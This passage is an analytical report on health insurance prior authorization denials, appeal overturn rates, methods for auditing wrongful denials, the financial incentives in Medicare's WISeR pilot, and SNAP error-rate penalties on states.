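For 2025, KFF found that insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in ACA marketplace plans. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have no automatic independent review, so their insurers have less reason to concede. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, has suggested that this partly explains the gap. The higher reversal rate in Medicare Advantage therefore doesn't show that its insurers made worse initial decisions.

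The 2024 figure (80.7%) and the 2025 figure (67%) cover different sets of appeals, so the drop doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became more accurate or less willing to reverse their denials. The 2024 figure counts every appeal, urgent or not, at every insurer. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers with 69% of enrollment, and it weights their percentages by number of members because CMS didn't require them to publish the number of appeals.

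The weighting alone can produce a large drop. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, and the other receives 100 and reverses 40%. The overturn rate is 940 / 1,100 = 85% if the appeals are pooled, but 65% if the two insurers' rates are weighted by membership. Something like this probably happened here. In 2024, patients appealed only 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which also had the lowest overturn rate, so Kaiser barely affected the pooled figure but counts for much more in an average weighted by members.

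Some of the individual figures are also hard to interpret. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS has proposed requiring counts and standard denominators, which would solve both problems, but the proposal wouldn't require figures for each type of service.

### Why insurers with fewer requests deny a larger share

Denial rates have a denominator problem too. KFF found that in 2024 most Medicare Advantage insurers that received more requests per member denied a smaller share of them. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of denials per member, which turns out to be almost the same at three of the largest insurers:

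| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but members of the two insurers were about equally likely to face a denial, probably because insurers differ in which services require authorization. Requiring it for many routine services lowers an insurer's denial rate, because the insurer approves nearly all of those requests. Screening only the most doubtful services raises the rate, as does exempting doctors with a good record, a practice called gold carding, because both leave out requests that the insurer would have approved anyway.

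An insurer could therefore lower its denial rate by demanding paperwork for more services, which would make things worse for patients. Denials per member are harder to lower this way, and Centene stands out on that measure. But it still doesn't show how many denials were wrong, or how many requests doctors never made because of the paperwork.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

Overall figures can hide very high denial rates for some services. In June 2026 the inspector general published two studies of patients leaving hospital for further care: *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, on skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, on long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Both used data on every request that 19 insurers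 handled in June 2024. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026).

The first three columns of figures below come from the studies, and the last two follow from them by the same arithmetic as before.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversed, as a share of all denials | Never appealed |
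|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 64% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 69% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |

The 95% overturn rate for skilled nursing, which made the headlines, is strong evidence that something was wrong with the initial reviews. Even if insurers conceded many cases for convenience, they rarely thought an appealed denial was worth defending. The rate is much weaker evidence about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rates for the two other facility types are far lower, but insurers reversed only a slightly smaller share of all denials for those facilities.

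Money may explain the gap in overturn rates. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for skilled nursing, so insurers save more by defending denials of the first two. But the skilled nursing denials may just have been weaker.

Patients who won their appeals still lost time. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, usually while the patient waited in a hospital bed. LeadingAge represents care providers and had asked for the OIG investigation.

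NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, reviews requests for several insurers and handled half of those for skilled nursing. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reported that, in the other study, naviHealth denied 73% of the requests it handled for long-term care hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation.

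LeadingAge says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to make these decisions. The 97% covers only denials that patients appealed, so LeadingAge goes too far when it treats the figure as a measure of how often such tools are wrong. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the average rate of 18%, insurers reversed about 17% of all its denials, or 2.4% of the requests it handled. The 90% error rate that plaintiffs allege for nH Predict, naviHealth's forecasting software, is also based on appealed denials. The studies compare contractors, not tools, so they can't show what the software contributed to any of these figures.

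Denial rates varied widely between insurers, from 0.4% to 23% for skilled nursing. For long-term care hospitals, CVS denied 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the other 16 insurers together denied 42%. For rehabilitation, UnitedHealth denied 66%, Humana 54%, CVS 51% and the rest 41%. Overturn rates also varied, from 14% to 86% for rehabilitation.

All these insurers are supposed to cover what traditional Medicare covers. Unless their patients differ enormously, some insurers must be denying many valid requests or others approving many invalid ones, but the spread in denial rates doesn't show which. A few of the extreme rates also come from very small numbers of requests. Highmark denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals, but TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* notes that the insurer received only 63.

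Insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, against 11% for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers thought these residents could get enough care by returning to their nursing home, while others thought severe impairments would keep them from benefiting from daily therapy. These reasons could be right in some cases and poor excuses in others, and the only way to tell is to check the medical files.

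The inspector general accepts that these studies can't determine whether a denial was appropriate, and plans to review a sample of case files next. It also asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with that recommendation, which the inspector general's website still lists as unimplemented.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

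The inspector general has done a case-file review before. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it randomly selected 250 of the prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Three were ineligible. Coding experts and, where necessary, physicians checked the other 247 against Medicare's coverage rules.

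An estimated 13.3% of the denials met the rules and were therefore wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. This estimate covers all denials, including those nobody appealed. In a separate sample of denied payments for care already given, the estimate was 18.1%.

Many of the wrongful prior authorization denials came from criteria that insurers had added themselves. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such rule. In other cases, insurers asked for records they didn't need or already had. Software caused some of the payment errors. One system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

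The study found that insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials within three months. In the sample, every wrongful denial that someone appealed was reversed, so the rest mostly stood because nobody had challenged them. Reversals of wrongful denials amounted to just 2.8% of all denials (with an interval of 1.4% to 5.7%), while KFF's figures imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of their 2019 denials on appeal. The periods and insurers don't match exactly, but this suggests that perhaps half of the reversals involved denials that had been correct under Medicare's rules. That is another reason not to treat the 9% for 2024 as a minimum.

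The study's design may partly explain why its 13.3% figure is so much lower than the overturn rates of 80% or 95%. A single physician could find a service unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary, which tilts the result toward upholding denials. The reviewers also knew that every file was a denial, and the coding experts saw the insurer's reasons for it, which could have swayed them in either direction. The study left out approvals, so it can't be used to estimate false approvals.

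A deployer that wants to measure both errors could improve on this design as follows:

1. Write down what counts as an error. The inspector general couldn't always tell whether CMS would allow an insurer's extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. A federal rule that took effect in 2023 has since made it clearer that Medicare Advantage coverage can't be stricter than traditional Medicare's.
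2. Draw the sample at random from all decisions, approvals as well as denials, and include requests that claimants abandoned. Sample small groups of special concern, such as nursing home residents, more heavily.
3. Restore each file to what it contained on the day of the decision. Remove the outcome, the model's score and any sign of an appeal.
4. Have two qualified people judge each file independently, and a third settle disagreements, with the same procedure whichever way they lean.
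5. Unseal the later records and judge again. This separates decisions that were wrong on the file from those that were wrong only on the full facts.
6. Weight the results to match the full set of decisions, and publish them with their margins of error.

Mixing approvals with denials keeps reviewers from guessing the outcome, and the deployer needs both to calculate the false-denial rate. In the invented example of 1,000 claims, re-reviewing the 120 denials would reveal 45 false ones. The deployer also has to know that 855 of the 880 approvals were valid, which makes 900 valid claims in total and a false-denial rate of 5%.

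Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the two measures to very different degrees. Suppose they misjudge 5% of correct decisions and 5% of wrong ones. In the same example, 37.5% of denials are wrong, and the reviewers would report 38.8%. Only 2.8% of approvals are wrong, but the reviewers would report 7.6%, because the valid approvals they mistakenly call wrong would outnumber the real false approvals. A deployer can correct for this if it knows its reviewers' error rates, which it can estimate by slipping in files whose answer an expert panel has already agreed on.

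Random sampling is better than targeted sampling for estimating how often denials are wrongful. The inspector general advised CMS to aim its audits at services with a history of wrongful denials. This is good advice for finding more of them, but a rate from those audits would overstate the problem in other services.

### How many files to review

For a simple random sample, the number of files needed is roughly

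n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. If a deployer expects about 13% of its denials to be wrong and wants to know the true share within three percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.03² = 483 files. Other goals need more or fewer:

| What the deployer wants to know | Expected rate | Margin | Files |
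|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of denials, roughly | 13% | ±5 points | 174 |
| Wrong share of denials | 13% | ±3 points | 483 |
| Wrong share of denials, precisely | 13% | ±2 points | 1,087 |
| Wrong share of denials, with no prior idea of the rate | 50% | ±3 points | 1,068 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 3% | ±1 point | 1,118 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, unless that total is small. A sample of 483 is about as informative for four million denials as for 12,000, so a large insurer has little excuse for not reviewing one. At $200 per file, the review would cost less than $100,000.

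Uneven sampling raises the number of cases needed for a given precision. The inspector general took only 50 cases from the two insurers with the most denials, to limit their work, and 120 from the nine with the fewest. Each case from the first group represented about 104 denials, and each case from the second about 21. A simple random sample of 247 cases would have given an interval about 8.4 points wide, but the actual interval is more than 10 points wide. The study was about as precise as a simple random sample of 165 cases.

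Comparing two error rates requires reviewing even more files. Suppose a deployer installs new software and wants to detect a rise from 13% to 18% in the share of denials that are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, it must review about 820 denials from before the installation and 820 from after. Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. If an auditor checks 30 denials and finds nothing wrong, the true share of wrong denials could still be almost 10%.

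### Approving some borderline claims at random

Re-review can only use what is in the file, and for a denied claim the most useful evidence may never exist. When a patient enters a skilled nursing facility, the daily notes soon show whether she needed skilled care, but if the insurer denies the stay, nobody writes those notes. A model trained on past decisions lacks the same evidence for denied claims.

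One solution is to approve a random fraction of the claims that fall just below the threshold and see how many turn out to be valid. If the invented system with a threshold of 60% handled 10,000 claims instead of 1,000, about 550 would score between 40% and 60%, and the system would deny them all. Approving a fifth of these at random would give the deployer 110 cases to follow, of which about 60 would be valid and 50 invalid. That is enough to estimate the valid share in this band to within about nine percentage points.

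The 50 false approvals cost $100,000 at $2,000 each. The deployer also avoids 60 false denials, worth $480,000 at the earlier figure of $8,000 each, so the experiment has a net benefit of $380,000. If the deployer values the harm of a false denial at only $500, it pays a net $70,000 for the information.

This is easier to justify than most experiments on claimants, because it never takes away anything they would have received. It is still a lottery between people with similar claims, and a public agency may need legal authority to run one. The experiment also shouldn't include operations or drugs that can seriously harm someone who doesn't need them. The results apply only to the band it tests, so they don't cover valid claims that the model scores at 5%, which may be its worst mistakes.

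### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

A deployer can sometimes learn about borderline claims without changing any decisions. If it assigns claims to human reviewers at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix, so differences in their denial rates reflect how strict they are. Economists have used this approach to study judges and disability examiners.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 files. The lenient one denies 80, and a blind re-review finds that 24 of these denials (30%) were wrong. The strict one denies 140, of which 64 (46%) were wrong. Being stricter produced 60 extra denials, and 40 of them (67%) were wrong. A deployer that considers a false denial at least as bad as a false approval should approve anything with more than a 50% chance of being valid. The extra denials fail that test on average, even though most of the strict reviewer's denials were right.

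The method also works with outcomes other than errors. If 12 more of the strict reviewer's patients return to hospital, that is one return for every five extra denials. This assumes that the reviewers affect patients only through their denials. If the strict reviewer is also slower, some of the harm may come from the delay. It also assumes that the strict reviewer is stricter about every kind of case. If one is tough on scans and the other on injections, the strict reviewer's denials don't include all of the lenient reviewer's, so subtracting one total from the other is misleading.

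The comparison between naviHealth and other contractors fails because nobody assigned requests to them at random. Patients of the insurers that hire naviHealth may be sicker or healthier than other patients, or use different hospitals. An insurer with two contractors, or two versions of a model, could avoid this problem by randomly splitting incoming requests between them for a month.

### What governments measure routinely

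Federal agencies already use random samples to look for money they shouldn't have paid. The law requires them to estimate improper payments every year in programs at significant risk of making them. In traditional Medicare, contractors draw a random sample of claims, ask for the medical records and check whether each payment followed the rules. The result is a national error rate and a dollar figure that Congress and the press can follow from year to year.

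Improper payments aren't the same as false approvals. The definition includes underpayments, and a payment can be improper because a doctor's signature is missing, even if the patient needed the care. Missing paperwork therefore inflates this measure of overpayment, just as it inflates the overturn rate as a measure of wrongful denial. Some overpayments also have nothing to do with approving care. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports audits that found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years. The plans had exaggerated how sick their members were, which raised what the government paid them.

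Still, the evidence of wrongful approvals is substantial. Connole recounts that AHIP, in its reply to the June studies, cited a 2018 inspector general report, which estimated that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. This is compatible with the evidence of wrongful denials, because traditional Medicare, which rarely reviews a stay in advance, may approve too many stays while Medicare Advantage insurers deny too many.

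Nothing comparable exists for false denials in Medicare Advantage. CMS audits a sample of insurers each year and checks some of their denials, but according to the inspector general, CMS doesn't calculate what share of denials are inappropriate. The estimate of 13.3%, published in 2022, is based on denials from June 2019, which predate much of the current software. CMS intends to require more detailed data from insurers starting with the 2027 plan year, and a bill in Congress would require them to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. KFF found no public data on prior authorization for the employer plans that cover most workers with job-based insurance.

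Insurers could publish their own measurements of these errors, but the most prominent recent audit didn't measure them. In November 2026, UnitedHealth released an audit of how its insurance arm writes the clinical criteria behind its coverage decisions. The audit found only minor faults, but it didn't examine how the company applies those criteria, according to Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

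Massachusetts shows how a regulator can use better data. In 2025 it made insurers report the number of requests for each type of service. It then banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including some, such as physical therapy, for which insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all.

Some benefit programs review samples of their denials. States must re-investigate random samples of both denied and paid unemployment claims. Investigators can contact the claimant and the former employer, so they can find evidence that was never in the file. Food-aid reviewers also check denials and terminations, although the financial penalties for states depend on payment errors.

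## How contracts, targets and penalties move the threshold

An insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money unless the claimant appeals and wins. The inspector general's figures on skilled nursing give a rough idea of how much that is worth. Traditional Medicare pays about $16,000 for a nursing stay. Patients appeal 18% of denials, and insurers reverse 95% of those, so the chance that an insurer ends up reversing any one denial is 0.18 × 0.95 = 17.1%. On average, a wrongful denial then saves

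$16,000 × (1 − 0.171) = $13,264

Suppose a regulator fines the insurer for every denial reversed on appeal. The fine has to cancel an average gain of $13,264 but applies only 17.1% of the time, so it must be $13,264 / 0.171, or about $77,600, which is 4.85 times the claim. A fine equal to the claim would leave the insurer $10,528 ahead on average.

Even the $77,600 fine only makes the insurer indifferent about denying a claim it knows to be valid. With a doubtful claim, there is some chance that the denial is correct and costs nothing. Let C be the price of the claim, F the fine, p the probability that the claim is valid and r the chance that a wrongful denial gets reversed. Approving costs C. Denying costs p × r × (C + F) on average, if appeals never succeed for invalid claims. The two are equal at a threshold t when

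F / C = 1 / (t × r) − 1

The table gives the fine, as a multiple of the claim, that would lead an insurer interested only in cash to adopt each threshold.

| Threshold the regulator wants | Fine if patients appeal 18% of wrongful denials | Fine if they appeal 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (approve only certain claims) | 4.8 × | 0.3 × |
| 50% | 10.7 × | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 28.2 × | 5.6 × |

Fines of 10 or 28 times the claim seem impractical, so getting more people to appeal looks more promising than raising the fine. The regulator could also stop relying on appeals and instead re-review a random sample of denials, estimate the total number of wrongful ones and impose a fine for each. A fine of 83% of the claim would then cancel the gain from denying valid claims.

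These numbers depend on several assumptions. Patients with valid claims probably appeal more often than average, which would reduce the gain. The insurer may also have to pay for alternative care, and if it pays $4,000 for care at home whenever a denial stands, the average gain falls to $9,948. A patient sent home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense. But some reversals are only partial, so the insurer keeps part of the savings even when it loses an appeal.

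### What holds insurers back

An insurer that cared only about this calculation would deny nearly every request. But the insurers in the inspector general's study approved 88% of skilled nursing requests, so other pressures must be strong.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to outside review, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating. Medicare pays bonuses to plans with high ratings, so a small drop can cost a large insurer far more than it saves by denying a few nursing stays. But this pressure starts with an appeal, so it does little for the 82% of denials that nobody challenges.

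Wrongful denials can also drive customers away. If an insurer earns $1,000 a year from a typical member, a wrongful denial that saves it $13,264 is profitable unless the members who leave because of it would have stayed for a combined total of about 13 more years. Patients and their families might well leave, but most people choose a plan without knowing how it treats nursing requests. Lawsuits, such as the one over naviHealth's nH Predict software, could be much more expensive, though insurers would pay for them years after the denials.

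Federal law also requires Medicare Advantage insurers to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, and to pay back any shortfall. An insurer already at that minimum gains nothing by denying more. These pressures apply unevenly, which may partly explain why denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

### How Medicare pays the WISeR vendors

The WISeR pilot's contracts create a financial incentive by paying the six vendors a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend. Medicare reimburses its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

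A doctor in one of the six states can ask for prior authorization or skip it. If the doctor skips it, the regional contractor suspends the claim after treatment and sends it to the vendor, which asks for the medical records before deciding whether Medicare should pay. The vendor can earn money from refusals on either route. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for a refused prior authorization request, which CMS calls a non-affirmation, by multiplying four terms:

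payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

| Term | How CMS sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Medicare's average spending on an encounter that includes the service, from the previous 12 months of claims in the state, adjusted to local prices and without the patient's share | $2,000 |
| Discount | The share of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary | 5% |
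| Payment rate | The same for every service and state | 25% |
| Quality multiplier | 100% for a quality score of at least 85, 95% for a score of 60–84, and 90% for anything lower | 95% |

The discount excludes savings that Medicare's contractors were achieving before the pilot. With the invented values in the last column, the vendor earns $2,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.95 = $451 from a refusal.

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. If processing a request costs it $40, it needs refusals that stand on about 9% of all requests to cover its costs, whether 30% of the requests are invalid or 2%. If doctors learned the rules so well that almost every request was valid, an honest vendor would lose money. At Cohere's reported Texas approval rate of 84% after physician review, 100 requests would bring in about $7,200 at these example values, if all 16 refusals qualified for payment.

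### What a wrongful refusal earns

CMS won't pay the vendor for a refusal if the vendor approves a resubmission of the same request within 120 days. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the vendor bears the cost of each review.

Suppose a resubmission costs the vendor $50 to review, the first resubmission of a valid request always succeeds, and nobody wins an appeal. If doctors resubmit 60% of wrongly refused requests, a wrongful refusal earns the vendor about $150 more than a correct approval (0.4 × $451 − 0.6 × $50). The table shows how this amount changes with the resubmission rate and the price of the service, rounded to the nearest $10.

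| Share of wrongful refusals that doctors resubmit | Gain on a $2,000 injection | Gain on a $20,000 implanted device |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $250 | $2,690 |
| 60% | $150 | $1,780 |
| 90% | $0 | $410 |

For the injection, the resubmission rule removes the incentive only if at least nine in ten doctors persist. For the device, about 99 in 100 would have to persist, because the vendor's share rises with the price while the cost of another review barely changes.

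CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four main protections against improper refusals, the first of which is that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* quotes the head of one vendor, Humata Health, as saying that its computers can approve treatment but never refuse it. Clinician review makes a software fault alone less likely to block treatment, but the financial incentive to refuse remains because the clinician works for a company that earns money only when treatment is refused.

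CMS also takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. But a refused prior authorization request is not yet a denied claim, so nobody can appeal it directly. Before the doctor or patient can appeal, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment anyway, submit the bill and wait for Medicare to deny it. Few people are likely to do this for a $20,000 implant, so CMS will probably take back the payment for only a small share of wrongful refusals.

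The third protection limits a vendor to one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits. Under the guide, this limit lasts 120 days. If the doctor tries again after that, CMS treats the request as new, and another refusal can earn the vendor another payment. The vendor also keeps its payment for the original refusal if approval comes after the 120 days, for example when a patient gives up in January and gets approval in June.

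Finally, CMS audits decisions and lowers payments to vendors with poor accuracy or slow responses. The quality multiplier can cut a vendor's payments by at most 10%, which is less than a vendor could gain by refusing more often. For example, a vendor with 1,000 correct refusals and a perfect quality score earns $475 for each, or $475,000. If it adds 200 wrongful refusals that are not overturned and falls into the lowest quality band, it earns 1,200 × $427.50 = $513,000, which is $38,000 more.

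CMS has stronger tools outside the formula. It can withhold payment, demand a corrective plan or remove a vendor from the pilot, which runs until the end of 2031. Losing five years of business would outweigh the gains in these examples, so the threat of removal is probably the most effective protection if CMS looks for wrongful refusals and is willing to act on them.

Vendors can also earn money from refusals that have little to do with medicine. CMS lets them refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents, and its conditions for payment don't exclude such refusals. If a request lacks basic information, such as a valid Medicare number, it is dismissed instead, and the vendor earns nothing.

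Paying reviewers a share of savings doesn't always lead to bad results. Shi studied hospital auditors who also worked on commission and found large savings with no increase in return visits. But those auditors examined stays after the patient had received care, so their mistakes hurt the hospital's revenue first, whereas a WISeR vendor's mistake can stop a patient from getting treatment.

### What the released records show

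In March 2026, EFF sued for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) released about 1,000 pages in September, including vendor contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 pages in October.

The October records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes what they contain:

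| Vendor and state | What CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that made CMS question whether the company was following its guidance |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | CMS moved the deadline for an online portal from January 5 to February 5, and the portal still wasn't working by then |

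CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer if it missed further deadlines. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical problems, which it said had not affected clinical review. The released files contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Most of these complaints concern delays and administrative problems, which a badly prepared vendor could cause under any payment scheme. Only the letter to Virtix directly raises the possibility of improper denials. Virtix's high refusal rate and Innovaccer's plan to approve everything at first arose under the same payment formula, so the early results are better evidence of how ready the vendors were than of the incentive's effect. They also can't show how many refusals were wrong, because nobody has published a re-review of a random sample.

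Some delays occur between the vendor and the regional contractor. Every request needs a tracking number, which Medicare's system can take 24 to 36 hours to create. In Arizona, doctors received approval but then had their claims rejected because the number had not arrived, according to PYMNTS. Cantwell reports that in Washington, Virtix's portal showed updates only to the employee who submitted the request, so a case could stall when that person was away. Hospitals there added staff to deal with the paperwork, a cost that the vendor's payment formula does not include.

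In a letter published in June, Rep. DelBene and other House Democrats asked CMS for approval rates, appeal results and the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually paid (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026). CMS had not yet released comprehensive data. It had told the members that vendors took between one and three days to decide. They replied that this seems to measure the time until the vendor's decision, when the doctor may still be waiting for a tracking number. They also reported that doctors spent up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule a conversation with a reviewer, which then took place a week or more later.

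### CMS's defence and the fight in Congress

CMS argues that the pilot targets a small group of services with a record of waste, fraud or harm to patients. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives two examples, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, which some doctors provide to patients who may not benefit. Tahir reported that spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat chronic wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. The pilot excludes emergency care and doesn't change what Medicare covers. CMS also says its payment rules discourage improper refusals, because vendors pay for repeat reviews and risk losing money and their contracts.

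The case for some screening of skin substitutes is strong. It is weaker for spinal injections, which cost much less and where a delay can leave patients in pain for weeks. But the case for reviewing these services doesn't justify paying reviewers for each refusal. CMS could instead pay a flat fee per request and adjust it for errors found in a random sample of approvals and refusals. The easiest way to earn a flat fee is to approve every request unread, but the sample would catch that.

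CMS has started to exempt doctors who make at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. Vendors may relax these criteria but not tighten them. The vendor in the earlier example needs to refuse about 9% of requests to cover its costs, so it loses little by exempting these doctors. The exemptions spare them paperwork but don't change the vendor's incentive to refuse other doctors' requests.

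GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. Members of both parties have tried to stop the pilot. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee adopted a ban on funding it, but Congress left the ban out of the final law (KFF, *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*). The committee voted for another ban in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

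The House bill then stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue. That law expires on December 11, 2026, according to Hanson, so opponents can try again to stop the pilot in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Savings estimates and staff targets inside insurers

Insurers rarely publish the financial reasoning behind their review policies. The best source on it is *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained internal documents on post-hospital care from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna.

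UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. Its denial rate for skilled nursing was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The timing suggests that automation contributed but doesn't prove it. Insurers relaxed their reviews early in the pandemic, which makes 2020 an unusually low starting point, and UnitedHealthcare also changed who handled the requests.

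CVS's denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests that needed authorization grew by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, faster than membership. An insurer can therefore deny more care without becoming stricter about any one request. CVS estimated that denying inpatient admissions saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later forecast that a project using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing would save about $4 million a year, and within months raised the forecast to $77.3 million over three years.

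These estimates of avoided spending don't separate money saved on unnecessary care from money saved by wrongly denying necessary care, so a manager who has to meet a savings forecast gets equal credit for both.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Such predictions could help patients if the insurer used them to correct likely mistakes before sending a denial, but they could also help the insurer find denials that nobody would challenge. If software picked out cases in which only 5% of patients appeal, the average gain from wrongly denying a $16,000 stay would rise from $13,264 to $15,240, and the fine needed to cancel that gain would rise to 20 times the claim. The documents describing the discussion don't show that UnitedHealthcare put the idea into use.

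UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this type of care. Humana called the report partisan and misleading, and CVS said it misrepresented how the company uses prior authorization. The staff chose which documents to quote, so the savings estimates may not be typical of the companies' planning, but the denial rates are harder to dismiss.

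Targets for individual employees can have the same effect as a savings forecast. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers wanted staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length its software predicted. The previous target was 3%. UnitedHealth has said that the software only guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. If a case manager has 20 patients with a forecast of 17 days each, and the target applies to the total of 340 days, 1% allows 3.4 extra days. A single patient who needs five more days would exceed that, unless the case manager sends others home early. A forecast can't be that accurate for such a small group, so the target still pressures staff to make the stays fit the forecast.

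### Food aid and the errors that cost states money

The way a government measures public agencies' errors can also push them toward denial. In SNAP, the American food aid program, the federal government has paid for the benefits while states decide who receives them. Each state re-checks a random sample of the households it pays. It calculates a *payment error rate* by adding up overpayments and underpayments above a small tolerance and dividing the sum by the benefits paid. In fiscal 2024 the national rate was 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments.

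A household that should have received $300 but got $200 adds $100 to the errors. If the state wrongly refuses the same household, the refusal adds nothing, because the sample includes only households that receive benefits. States check refusals and terminations in a separate sample, which produces the *case and procedural error rate*. That rate also counts problems such as late or faulty notices, so it isn't a false-denial rate either.

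The difference will soon matter much more. Under the budget law of July 2025, states must start paying part of the benefits in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Their share depends on the payment error rate alone:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For fiscal 2028, a state can choose whether its 2025 or 2026 error rate determines its share of the cost. After that, the share depends on the rate three years earlier, so decisions that caseworkers make now will affect the bill for fiscal 2030. Only eight states had a rate below 6% in fiscal 2024.

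Because the amount a state owes jumps from one band to the next, a small drop in its error rate can save it a lot of money. A state that pays $1 billion in benefits with an error rate of 8.1%, or $81 million, would owe 10% of those benefits, or $100 million. Suppose it makes the paperwork so demanding that households with irregular earnings, who receive $20 million, drop out or are refused. If $6 million of that was overpaid, the errors fall to $75 million out of $980 million, or 7.7%, and the state owes only 5%, or $49 million. The change saves the state $51 million and denies households $14 million they were entitled to.

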